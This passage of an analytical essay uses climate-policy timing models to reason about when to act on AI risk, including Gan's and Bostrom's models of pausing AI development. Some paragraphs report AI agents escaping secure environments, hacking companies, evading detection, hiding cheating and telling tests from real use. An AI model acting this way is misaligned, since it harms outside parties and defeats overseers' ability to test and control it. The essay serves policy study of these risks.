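That result is relevant to the earlier worry that governments would keep AI restrictions after the reason for them had gone, because the policy provides from the start for loosening the limit after good news. But the proof assumes a single firm whose progress the regulator can measure and limit. Several competing companies in different countries would be harder to control, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to monitor and enforce the limit.

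### How likely the evidence must be to arrive in time

The earlier example, in which early action costs 2, can show how reliable learning has to be. There is a 30 percent chance of a real danger that would cause a loss of 20, and late action costs 5. Suppose late action always works, but the truth emerges in time only with probability q. If it does emerge, people pay 5 only when the danger is real, an average of 1.5. Otherwise they have to act blind and pay 5 whether or not there is any danger, because doing nothing would cost an average of 6. Waiting therefore costs

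1.5q + 5(1 − q)

This is less than 2 only if q is above about 0.86. If late action works 95 percent of the time, q has to be above about 0.94.

Whether waiting is better also depends on the cost of acting early. If early action costs 0.2, as some research might, waiting is never better, because waiting costs 1.5 even when people are certain to learn the truth. If early action costs 4, as a slowdown might, waiting is better whenever q is above 0.29. Doubts about whether evidence will arrive in time are therefore a much stronger argument for research than for a costly slowdown.

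The calculation assumes that people know when they have failed to learn the truth. Often there is only silence, which could mean either that there is no danger or that nobody has noticed it. Suppose people discover a real danger in time with probability q, and otherwise hear nothing. If q is 0.9, silence lowers the chance of danger from 30 percent to 4 percent, so they would sensibly do nothing. But they would sometimes be wrong, and the cost of waiting becomes

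1.5q + 6(1 − q)

Waiting is now better only if q is above 89 percent. This threshold rises with the size of the loss, because the loss falls on people misled by silence. It is 99.1 percent for a loss of 200 and 99.9 percent for a loss of 2,000, so with losses this large, treating silence as good news requires almost perfect detection.

### Whether evidence about AI meets that standard

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A UN scientific panel similarly warned in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be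 too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Nobody has measured q for AI, but Bengio and colleagues give a reason to think it may be falling. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. A test that finds no danger is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

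Some companies have already had to take precautions without knowing whether they were necessary. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Incidents that came to light in 2026 show that some warnings arrive before a catastrophe. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) adds that agents tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

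Partial evidence like these incidents can be enough to change a decision, even though it doesn't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, early action is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 40 percent. An incident raises that chance from 30 to 40 percent if it is about 1.6 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. An agent breaking out of containment and attacking other companies is plausibly at least that strong as evidence, though someone who thinks ordinary software faults explain such incidents would disagree.

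It is less clear whether the incidents are a reason to expect good warnings in future. People discovered these, but others may have gone undiscovered, and a more capable agent might hide its actions better. A q of 0.86 seems plausible for dangers that first cause visible trouble on a small scale, such as AI-assisted hacking, but much less so for a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is in wide use.

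### Knowledge that only stronger models can provide

One reply is that people can learn some of what they need to know only by building stronger models. Researchers can't observe how a system evades a particular safeguard until some system can. Holding back development would then delay the evidence as well as the danger. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight. They said more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and scaling them up had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

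The incidents reported since then weaken the first of those claims but support the second. OpenAI and Anthropic learned something about their agents that they could not have learned from much weaker ones, but they learned it partly from attacks on other companies. The agents escaped from internal environments, so even learning in the laboratory can harm outsiders.

The reply best supports building one stronger model and studying it thoroughly before building the next. It gives much less support to building several in quick succession, because each new model arrives before researchers have learned what they can from the last one. It also doesn't require wide release, except for harms that depend on how millions of people use a system. Gans suggests that laboratory tests for those harms may miss effects that appear only after people change their behaviour.

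Some early work could also make the evidence from stronger models more useful. Secure test environments, and tests that a model can't recognise, would raise q. In the example, increasing q from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the cost of waiting from 3.25 to 1.85. Early action costs 2, so waiting becomes the better choice if the improved tests cost less than 0.15. Researchers would have to develop those tests before the models that need them arrive, so the case for waiting in this example depends on some early spending.

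## Slow start-up and the cost of beginning late

Anyone who plans to act late relies on being able to act quickly. Inertia can make that very expensive or impossible, because there is a limit to how fast equipment, institutions and research fields can change. In the 1990s, some climate researchers saw inertia as a reason to cut emissions later, while others saw it as a reason to start at once.

### The case for later cuts

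In 1996, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* that the world could reach the same concentration of carbon dioxide more cheaply by making most of its emission cuts later. *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (Tol, 1998) lists their four reasons. Power stations last for decades, so deep early cuts would mean scrapping many that still work. Alternatives to fossil fuels get cheaper. Discounting makes later costs count for less, since money set aside for them earns interest. And natural processes have longer to remove carbon dioxide that people emit early.

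Interest and cheaper technology alone make it much less expensive to cut emissions later. If abatement gets 1 percent cheaper each year, a cut that costs $100 today will cost $82 in twenty years. At 5 percent interest, $31 invested today would pay for it.

Other models gave similar results. The IPCC's *Social, Environmental, and Economic Impacts of Alternative Pathways*, from its 2001 assessment, describes a comparison of two paths to 550 parts per million. The path with lower emissions in the early years cost more than the one designed by Wigley and colleagues, which started more gradually and made faster cuts later. The cheapest paths that modellers found overall tended to stay close to business as usual at first. These studies assumed that everyone knew the right target from the beginning and left out any difference in climate damage between the paths.

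Postponing cuts is different from doing nothing. Tol points out that the arguments from equipment and technology both require preparation, because someone has to develop the cheap alternatives that later cuts will depend on.

The plan also depends on later governments keeping to it. Tol notes that the cheapest path assumes a single decision-maker who lives long enough to carry it out. But later governments would inherit the expensive part, so they would have a reason to relax the target. If every generation paid the same share of its income, early cuts would be larger, though cuts would still increase over time.

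### Inertia and an unknown target

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, replied that the existing models understated inertia. In their own model, the cost of abatement in a given year is proportional to

x² + D² × A²

Here x is the share of emissions that society cuts, A is the increase in that share since the year before, and D is the inertia of the energy system in years. The x² term is the lasting cost of emitting less. The other term is the cost of changing, which rises steeply with speed. If society has to raise x by a fixed amount over n years, A is that amount divided by n. The total cost of changing over the n years is then proportional to 1/n, so halving the time doubles that cost.

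Earlier models behaved as if D were about 20 years, which is reasonable for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic. Buildings and transport networks can last more than 50 years, and without special policies, new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual potential.

The table shows how much starting in 2020 instead of 1997 would add to the total cost of meeting a known target. The ranges cover discount rates of 3 and 5 percent.

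| Target | 20 years of inertia | 50 years of inertia |
|---|---|---|
| 450 parts per million | 25–32% | 70–72% |
| 550 parts per million | 2–3% | 8–10% |

If the target was certain to be 550 ppm, waiting would cost little, as Wigley and colleagues had argued. Under business as usual, the concentration would not pass 550 ppm until about 2065, which left plenty of time to change the energy system. But it would pass 450 ppm around 2030.

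But nobody knew the right target, so Ha-Duong and colleagues gave equal odds to 450, 550 and 650 and assumed that people would learn the right one in 2020. The best cut for 2020 was then 9 to 14 percent, compared with 3 to 7 percent for a known target of 550. If people learned the target only in 2035, the best cut for 2020 rose to 21 percent, assuming high inertia and a 3 percent discount rate.

With high inertia and a 5 percent discount rate, the best cuts for 2020 would be 20, 4 and 3 percent for the three possible targets if people knew which one applied, an average of 9 percent. If they didn't know, the best cut would be 11 percent. This is higher than the average because discovering too late that the target is 450 means a very expensive rush, while discovering that it is 650 only means having spent somewhat too much too soon.

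The result also held with a different cost formula, in which change costs nothing extra unless it is faster than the natural replacement of equipment. The best cut was then 6 to 15 percent for an unknown target and 2 to 4 percent for a known target of 550.

Kolstad's model gave the opposite result because it let society make up for excess emissions later, whereas Ha-Duong and colleagues set a ceiling that society could never exceed. Their argument for early cuts is therefore only as strong as the case for a strict ceiling and for a real chance that it is low. Even then, it supports starting the policy ramp higher, with the deepest cuts still coming later.

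### Carbon lock-in

Carbon lock-in is the way existing plants, networks and institutions commit an economy to future emissions. It is weaker than value lock-in, because people can close a power station early if they accept the loss. But according to the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Capital cycles and the timing of climate change policy* (2002), new equipment is so expensive that firms are often reluctant to retire what they have, so today's investments affect emissions for a long time.

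The slow replacement of equipment is a reason to leave old plants running, but also to change quickly what people build next. Suppose every power station lasts 40 years, and a country replaces a fortieth of them each year. If it stops building coal plants today, the last one will retire in 40 years without any early closures. If it stops ten years from now, a quarter of its power stations will still be coal plants in 40 years, and the country will have to close them early or wait another ten years for the last one to retire.

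How long lock-in lasts depends on what people have built. The IPCC's *When Should the Response Be Made* estimates that people can replace household and office equipment within a few years and buildings and infrastructure within about 50, but that changing the layout of cities takes a century. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong found in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* that such differences between sectors matter most if action starts 20 years late or transport grows faster than expected.

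In DICE, society can choose any level of abatement each year, whatever it did the year before. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, show that this is why the optimal policy in models like DICE starts slowly. In their own model, society can cut emissions only by building up a stock of clean equipment, and building quickly costs more because skilled workers and factories are scarce. For example, insulating every building in a country over three decades is much cheaper than doing it in three months.

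Both kinds of model had the same costs and the same limit on total emissions. In the DICE-like model, the best plan was to spend $100 billion in the first year and cut emissions by 12 gigatonnes, about 40 percent of the world total, which is hardly possible in one year. In the model with equipment, the best plan was to spend $300 billion and cut less than 1 gigatonne. The carbon price was largely the same in both models, starting low and rising.

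So a low carbon price can go with heavy investment today. New equipment is valuable both because it avoids emissions this year and because society will need it later. For the same reason, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues would sometimes pay $25 to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide in a sector that is slow to change, even when avoiding a ton in another sector costs $15. This holds even if technology never improves.

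### Technology that improves with time or with use

If solar panels get cheaper every year whatever anyone does, a country that waits benefits from the lower prices without having to do anything. But panels may instead get cheaper because factories make more of them, which economists call learning by doing. In that case, waiting delays the lower prices.

The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* summarises work by Goulder and Mathai on how the timing of emissions cuts should depend on whether progress comes from research or from learning by doing. If research makes cutting emissions cheaper, more of the cuts should come later. Learning by doing also makes later cuts cheaper, which is a reason to wait, but each early cut adds to the experience that brings the cost down.

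*Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (Seshadri, 2018) shows that the outcome depends on the form the learning takes. The model minimizes the cost of avoiding a fixed total of emissions by a given date. If business-as-usual emissions are constant and there is no learning, abatement on the cheapest path grows by i/c a year, where i is the interest rate and c measures how steeply the cost per ton rises as cuts get deeper. With an interest rate of 3 percent and a c of 1.6, abatement grows by 1.9 percent a year.

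Suppose experience takes the same number of dollars off the cost of every later ton. Abatement then grows by

(i/c) × (1 − u)

where u is the share of the cost of the last ton that experience has removed. If u is 20 percent, growth falls to 1.5 percent. Because the total is fixed, slower growth means a higher start, so this kind of learning brings abatement forward. The total saving in dollars is the same in whatever order the cuts come, so the only question is when to collect it, and interest makes earlier better. If the interest rate is zero, this kind of learning has no effect on timing.

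Now suppose experience takes the same percentage off every later ton. Growth becomes

i/c + s/(c + 1)

where s is the percentage by which this year's abatement lowers costs. If s is 2 percent, abatement grows by 2.6 percent a year, so it starts lower and more of it comes late. A percentage discount saves most on the most expensive tons, so it is better to leave those until experience has made them cheaper.

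Seshadri reports that data on real technologies generally fit the percentage form, in which costs fall by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubles. Learning by doing is therefore a weaker argument for deep early cuts than it first appears. This is still no reason to postpone the start, because the experience comes from the early cuts.

Each year of delay adds more to the total cost when the deadline is closer. With the same interest rate and value of c, and no learning, Seshadri's formula implies that waiting one year adds 0.9 percent if the deadline is 80 years away, 7 percent if it is 20 years away, and 41 percent if it is 5 years away. Better technology would reduce these costs, but Goulder thinks it would offset only part of the cost of delay and says that nobody can quantify the effect.

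Delay can also send research in the wrong direction. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models scientists who choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, each of which builds on earlier discoveries. Dirty technology starts ahead and has the larger market, so it attracts the scientists and gets further ahead. If it improves by 2 percent a year while clean technology stands still, the gap is 22 percent wider after ten years. If the scientists then switch, clean technology needs an extra ten years to catch up.

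If clean energy can easily replace dirty energy, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend redirecting research toward clean technology at once, through subsidies as well as a carbon tax. Governments can withdraw the support after clean technology has moved ahead. In the paper's numerical example, this advice holds for different discount rates. But if clean energy is a poor substitute, governments have to intervene permanently.

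AI developers face a similar choice of direction if some ways of building AI are easier to inspect and control than others. The longer researchers improve a design that is hard to control, the more capability a company would lose by switching to one that is easier to control.

### Early and late work on AI risk

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* considers the same problem for research and organising. It identifies one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that can make earlier work more valuable.

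The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant threats less clearly than near ones. A person who starts later knows more about what is needed. Someone who starts early could spend ten years making a certain kind of AI safe, only to find that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

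Course setting means working out what to do and getting people to work on it. It is best done early, because if a field is training specialists when it needs generalists, every year before someone notices adds to the waste. Ord counts his essay as an example of course setting.

Self-improvement gives a person or organisation a lasting increase in ability. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because there are more years to use it. An organisation gains in the same way from better management, or from anything that makes it less likely to collapse.

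Growth is work that produces more workers or more money later. Ord thinks one hour spent building a movement early could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. The increase slows after the most interested people have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it unstable. Like early spending on clean equipment, early spending on a research field may produce few results in its first year and still be worthwhile.

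Serial depth is the number of steps that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so leaving all of it until the last year would fail. Ord is least certain about this effect, because the business examples suggest lead times of only a couple of years.

Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and do more direct research on particular risks after that. Direct research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or course setting might be ten times as valuable then as later. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades academics to take it seriously.

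Much of this advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In the survey that Ord used, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Someone who now expects dangerous systems within a few years has much less time to benefit from growth. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection today, because researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Ord's reasoning therefore supports doing much more direct research now than it did in 2014.

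### A programme that takes three years

When the steps of a project must be done one after another, starting late lowers the chance of finishing in time, even if money is plentiful. Suppose a safety programme takes three years whatever its budget, and the AI system it has to be ready for has a 15 percent chance of arriving each year. If the programme starts now, the chance that it finishes before the system arrives is 0.85³, or 61 percent. If it starts a year later, it finishes four years from now, and the chance falls to 0.85⁴, or 52 percent.

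In the model of Ha-Duong and colleagues, society could still meet its target after a delay by paying more, but here no amount of money recovers the lost nine percentage points. The table shows the chance of finishing in time at other rates of arrival.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| 15% | 61% | 52% | 44% |
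| 25% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

A year's delay to a three-year programme does the most damage when the yearly chance of arrival is 25 percent. If the chance is much higher, the programme will probably be too late even without the delay, and people would do better to look for something quicker.

The delay matters because nobody knows when the system will arrive. If everyone knew it would arrive in exactly ten years, they could start in year seven and lose nothing.

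Nearsightedness can still justify waiting, but starting a year later multiplies the chance of being in time by 0.85, so the programme has to become about 18 percent more useful to make up for it. If a programme designed today has a 50 percent chance of addressing the right problem, waiting is better only if next year's version would have more than a 59 percent chance. Someone who puts off the work to build up resources likewise needs them to grow by about 18 percent a year. A young movement might grow that fast, but money in a bank account won't.

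Even Ord's tenfold difference in usefulness justifies postponing research only if the improvement comes in less than 14 years. With a 15 percent chance of arrival each year, waiting 14 years reduces the chance of being in time to a tenth of what it was.

People can start a programme without committing to all of it. If the first year goes to recruiting and planning and takes a tenth of the budget, they can pay for that year now and decide about the rest when they know more. They then risk only a tenth of the money and can still finish by the earlier date.

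### When AI systems do the research

The comparison with power stations is weakest where AI can do the work itself. A new generation of power stations takes decades to build, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has a good enough one and the computers to run them. In 2014, Ord could not count on AI systems to write code or run experiments. If they can do most of the work in a safety programme, a three-year lead time might shrink to months.

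Suppose that a year from now AI will triple the speed of the research. A programme that starts today will by then have two years of work left at today's speed, which will take eight months. Its chance of finishing in time is 76 percent. A programme that starts in a year will do all three years of work in one year, and its chance is 72 percent. Waiting a year therefore lowers the chance by about four percentage points, instead of nine without the speed-up.

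However, the same AI would probably also speed up the development of the dangerous system. If that development also goes three times as fast, the yearly chance of the system arriving rises from 15 to 39 percent. The chances of finishing in time then return to 61 percent for a programme that starts now and 52 percent for one that starts in a year. Automation therefore makes waiting safer only if it speeds up safety research more than AI development.

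Some of the work also takes calendar time, however fast the research goes. Building trust is an example, because people usually judge a system by its record. To be 95 percent confident that serious failures happen less than once in ten years, an operator needs about 30 years without one. A hundred independent copies could build up that record in under four months, but a fault that takes a year to appear would not show up in that time. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so AI systems that do research would need such a record too.

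Laws take time because people have to agree on them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. An AI system could draft such a law in minutes, but legislators would still have to negotiate it, and a new regulator would have to hire staff and win the cooperation of companies. Similarly, Goulder argues that a less efficient climate policy that can start soon may cost less overall than a better one that takes years to adopt.

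The order of the work therefore matters. Suppose the three-year programme consists of two years of research and one year of law-making, that people can do them in either order but not at the same time, and that AI can't shorten the law-making. Suppose also that a year from now, AI will triple the speed of both safety research and AI development. The table shows what people gain from different uses of the year before this speed-up.

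| Use of the year before the speed-up | Time needed afterwards | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Law-making | 8 months | 61% |
| Research | 16 months | 44% |
| Nothing | 20 months | 38% |

The year of research saves only four months later, because AI would by then do the same work three times as fast. The year of law-making saves a full year when each year is much more dangerous. If people could do both at once, starting now, the chance would be 72 percent.

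An early law may turn out to be useless, because legislators are nearsighted too. If it does, the year is wasted and the chance falls to 38 percent. Even if the research is certain to be useful, starting with the law is still better than starting with research if the law has more than about a 28 percent chance of remaining useful. A law that lets a regulator inspect models and set limits is more likely to remain useful than one that fixes the limits in advance, because the regulator can change the limits as people learn more.

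## When to slow AI development for safety research

Slowing AI development is the closest counterpart to cutting emissions, and people who favour a slowdown have to decide when to slow down and by how much. But cutting emissions reduces warming directly, whereas a slowdown helps mainly by giving safety researchers more time. If they learn nothing useful in that time, slowing down may only prolong people's exposure to the dangerous systems they already have.

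Two papers give very different advice on when to pause AI development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) finds that a pause does the most good early, before the most dangerous systems exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favors moving quickly until those systems exist, then pausing briefly before deploying them.

### What a month of delay is worth

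Gan follows one AI company through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research (making its models stronger), 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months and stronger models speed up research, so the company makes half of the progress in the last three months.

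The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly hazard is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk from having a model as capable as the current one, k is the step risk from each unit of new capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

A short pause therefore has a benefit and a cost. Let A be the hazard still ahead, which is the sum of all the monthly hazards from now to the end of the takeoff period. If a month of safety research adds m to the stock of knowledge, it removes about m × A of that hazard. Step risk stops during the pause because the company isn't training anything stronger, but the existing model still carries a hazard of w each month. A month's pause is worth

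m × A − w

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, or a total hazard of 1.386. For a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share, m is 0.086, and w starts at 0.002. The first month of pause therefore lowers cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117.

The value of a month's pause falls as the company advances, and it turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to have around, and there is less future risk for new knowledge to reduce. Nordhaus's climate policy ramp puts the deepest emissions cuts late, but a pause in AI development is most valuable at the start, because knowledge gained early reduces risk at every later stage.

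The value of a pause also depends on what the company does during it. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety, it learns about twice as fast. The first month is then worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

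These dates don't depend on the overall level of risk. Halving every hazard would halve both m × A and w, so the two would still be equal in the same month. Someone who thinks 75 percent is far too high could accept the schedule and think that less is at stake.

### A pause of twelve months

If the company pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. After the pause, the company follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half.

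Gan also considers two reasons to wait. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from early models might not fully apply to later ones. The table shows the best month to start the pause under each assumption and the remaining chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that lasts | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
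|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both reasons for it apply, and even then it lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. Waiting by mistake can raise the risk by more than that. If productivity stays the same and knowledge lasts, Gan's formulas imply that a pause starting in month 9.2 leaves a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15. A company that can't tell which case it is in therefore has some reason to start its pause early.

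### Judgements rather than measurements

The main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 percent, are judgements rather than measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan calls the results an illustration of what those judgements imply, and cites much lower estimates of the risk, such as the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

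The most important input to Gan's model is the productivity of safety research. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the risk would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research, then calculates how productive the research would have to be to reduce the risk that much. The model therefore shows what follows if the AI Futures Project is right about how much regulation would help, but it can't be evidence that a pause works.

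The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as Gan assumes, the risk with the 12-month safety pause is 38 percent instead of 15 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the risk is 56 percent. If the research achieves nothing, the risk is 76 percent, slightly higher than with no pause.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late in the period stays useful for longer, and late slowdowns look better than they do under this assumption.

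After a pause, a company can catch up by using the computing power it gained while waiting. If it puts half of its computing power back into capability research after a 12-month pause at the start, it finishes only about 5 months late. In the model, this lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points even if the safety research was useless, because the company spends less time at the more dangerous levels. But this result assumes that each advance is equally risky at any speed (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms). If rushing makes advances riskier, the catch-up could make the pause harmful. People who worry about this call the unused computing power an "overhang".

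Some of the safety benefit of a slowdown is available without one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. Every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on how much further benefit it would bring.

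### Limiting the danger or limiting the delay

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing AI development at leading US companies. One is a temporary pause. Another would set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. A third would require companies to use older models, for example nine months old, for their own AI research. The fourth would cap the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1 percent a month.

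The first three options fix how companies use their computing power or models, so they make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A cap fixes the risk instead, so the length of the delay is uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies delays development by up to 12 months at the assumed productivity of safety research. The delay rises to 25 months if the research is half as productive and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

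A government might want to promise both a cap on risk and a maximum delay of a year, so that a rival can't overtake. To meet the cap, researchers have to reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, which takes at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, even with all computing power devoted to safety. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

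Gan finds a policy that keeps them at 69 percent or more. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path and puts all its spare computing power into safety. That leaves a risk of 8 percent if productivity is at the 69 percent minimum, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Ha-Duong and colleagues' strict ceiling on carbon dioxide favored early cuts for much the same reason, because the required work takes time and money can speed it up only so far.

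### The cost of delay to people alive today

Bostrom measures the harm from delay in lives, rather than in lost customer services as Gan does. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

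Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, launching it immediately increases life expectancy only if x is below 33 percent.

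These figures compare launching now with never launching. To find the best date, let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r the yearly rate at which safety work lowers that chance, and d the chance that a person dies in a given year from other causes. Apart from a small correction, Bostrom's formula implies that people should keep waiting as long as

r × p > d × (1 − p)

The left side is the risk that another year of safety work removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The structure is similar to Gan's rule, with ordinary deaths as the cost of standing still. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for different initial risks:

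| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. The longest waits are justified when safety improves at a rate between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

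Discounting can favour caution about AI, although it favoured later emissions cuts in the climate debate. At a discount rate of 3 percent, someone who faces a 20 percent risk of dying at launch, falling by 10 percent a year, should wait 2.6 years, compared with 8 months without discounting. Most of the extra life from a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so discounting reduces its value, while death at launch would come immediately. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, discounting favours launching sooner, and the best choice in this case is to launch at once.

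Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Until an AI with general human-level abilities exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for a few months or years once such an AI exists. In some cases it is even worth speeding up development before then.

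### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

Bostrom's waiting times are probably too short even for people alive today. He sets the death rate, d, at 2.5 percent a year, because a constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive now will die several decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a year's delay than the model implies.

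If safety improves by 10 percent a year and d is 2.5 percent, people should launch once the risk falls to 19 percent. With the actual death rate, they should wait until it falls to about 6 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because today's population will age in the meantime.

The person-affecting view also leaves out everyone who would live later. Bostrom left that question for future work, but notes that his 2003 paper found very long delays could be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If only humanity's survival matters, the same rule can be applied with Stern's 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction in place of the personal death rate. People should then launch only when the risk falls below 1 percent, which takes 29 years from a 20 percent start. This assumes that safety research keeps improving at the same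 pace throughout, which is doubtful. But the wait is 29 years rather than about 11 because the calculation no longer counts only the futures of people alive today.

The model also assumes that the medical benefits come only with superintelligence and reach everyone at once. Pausing frontier AI development wouldn't stop doctors and scientists from using existing AI systems, and new treatments would lower the risk of dying during the wait. Bostrom accepts this. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a lower risk of death than a 10-year wait does now.

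He doesn't treat the results as a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can go wrong. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it matters. Development might move to less careful countries or to military programmes. A temporary ban could become permanent, and the government might need a powerful system to enforce it.

### Whether the finished system is safe to study

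Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the risk between building a dangerous system and deploying it. In Bostrom's models, catastrophe can come only at launch, so the best time to pause is when the system is finished and researchers can safely study it for as long as they like. In Gan's, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists, which makes that the worst time to pause. At the end of the full-speed path, the state risk alone is a hazard rate of about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause there carries a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

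In 2026, AI agents escaped from internal test environments, which is evidence against the assumption that a finished system is harmless until launch. None of the escapes caused a catastrophe, so they don't establish a monthly risk anywhere near 45 percent. They also support part of Bostrom's case, because researchers couldn't have learned as much from weaker agents. A company that relies on a late pause would need secure containment ready beforehand.

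The two accounts also overlap more than their slogans suggest, since neither paper makes a case for a long pause while AI systems are still weak. Gan's model starts only when AI can fully automate software engineering, so it has no results for an earlier pause.

### Rivals who catch up

DICE has a single planner who chooses emissions for the whole world. Nobody has that power over AI, so the risk of being overtaken limits how long a company or country can slow down.

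*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress in this scenario comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. The lag and the 12 months are again the AI Futures Project's judgements.

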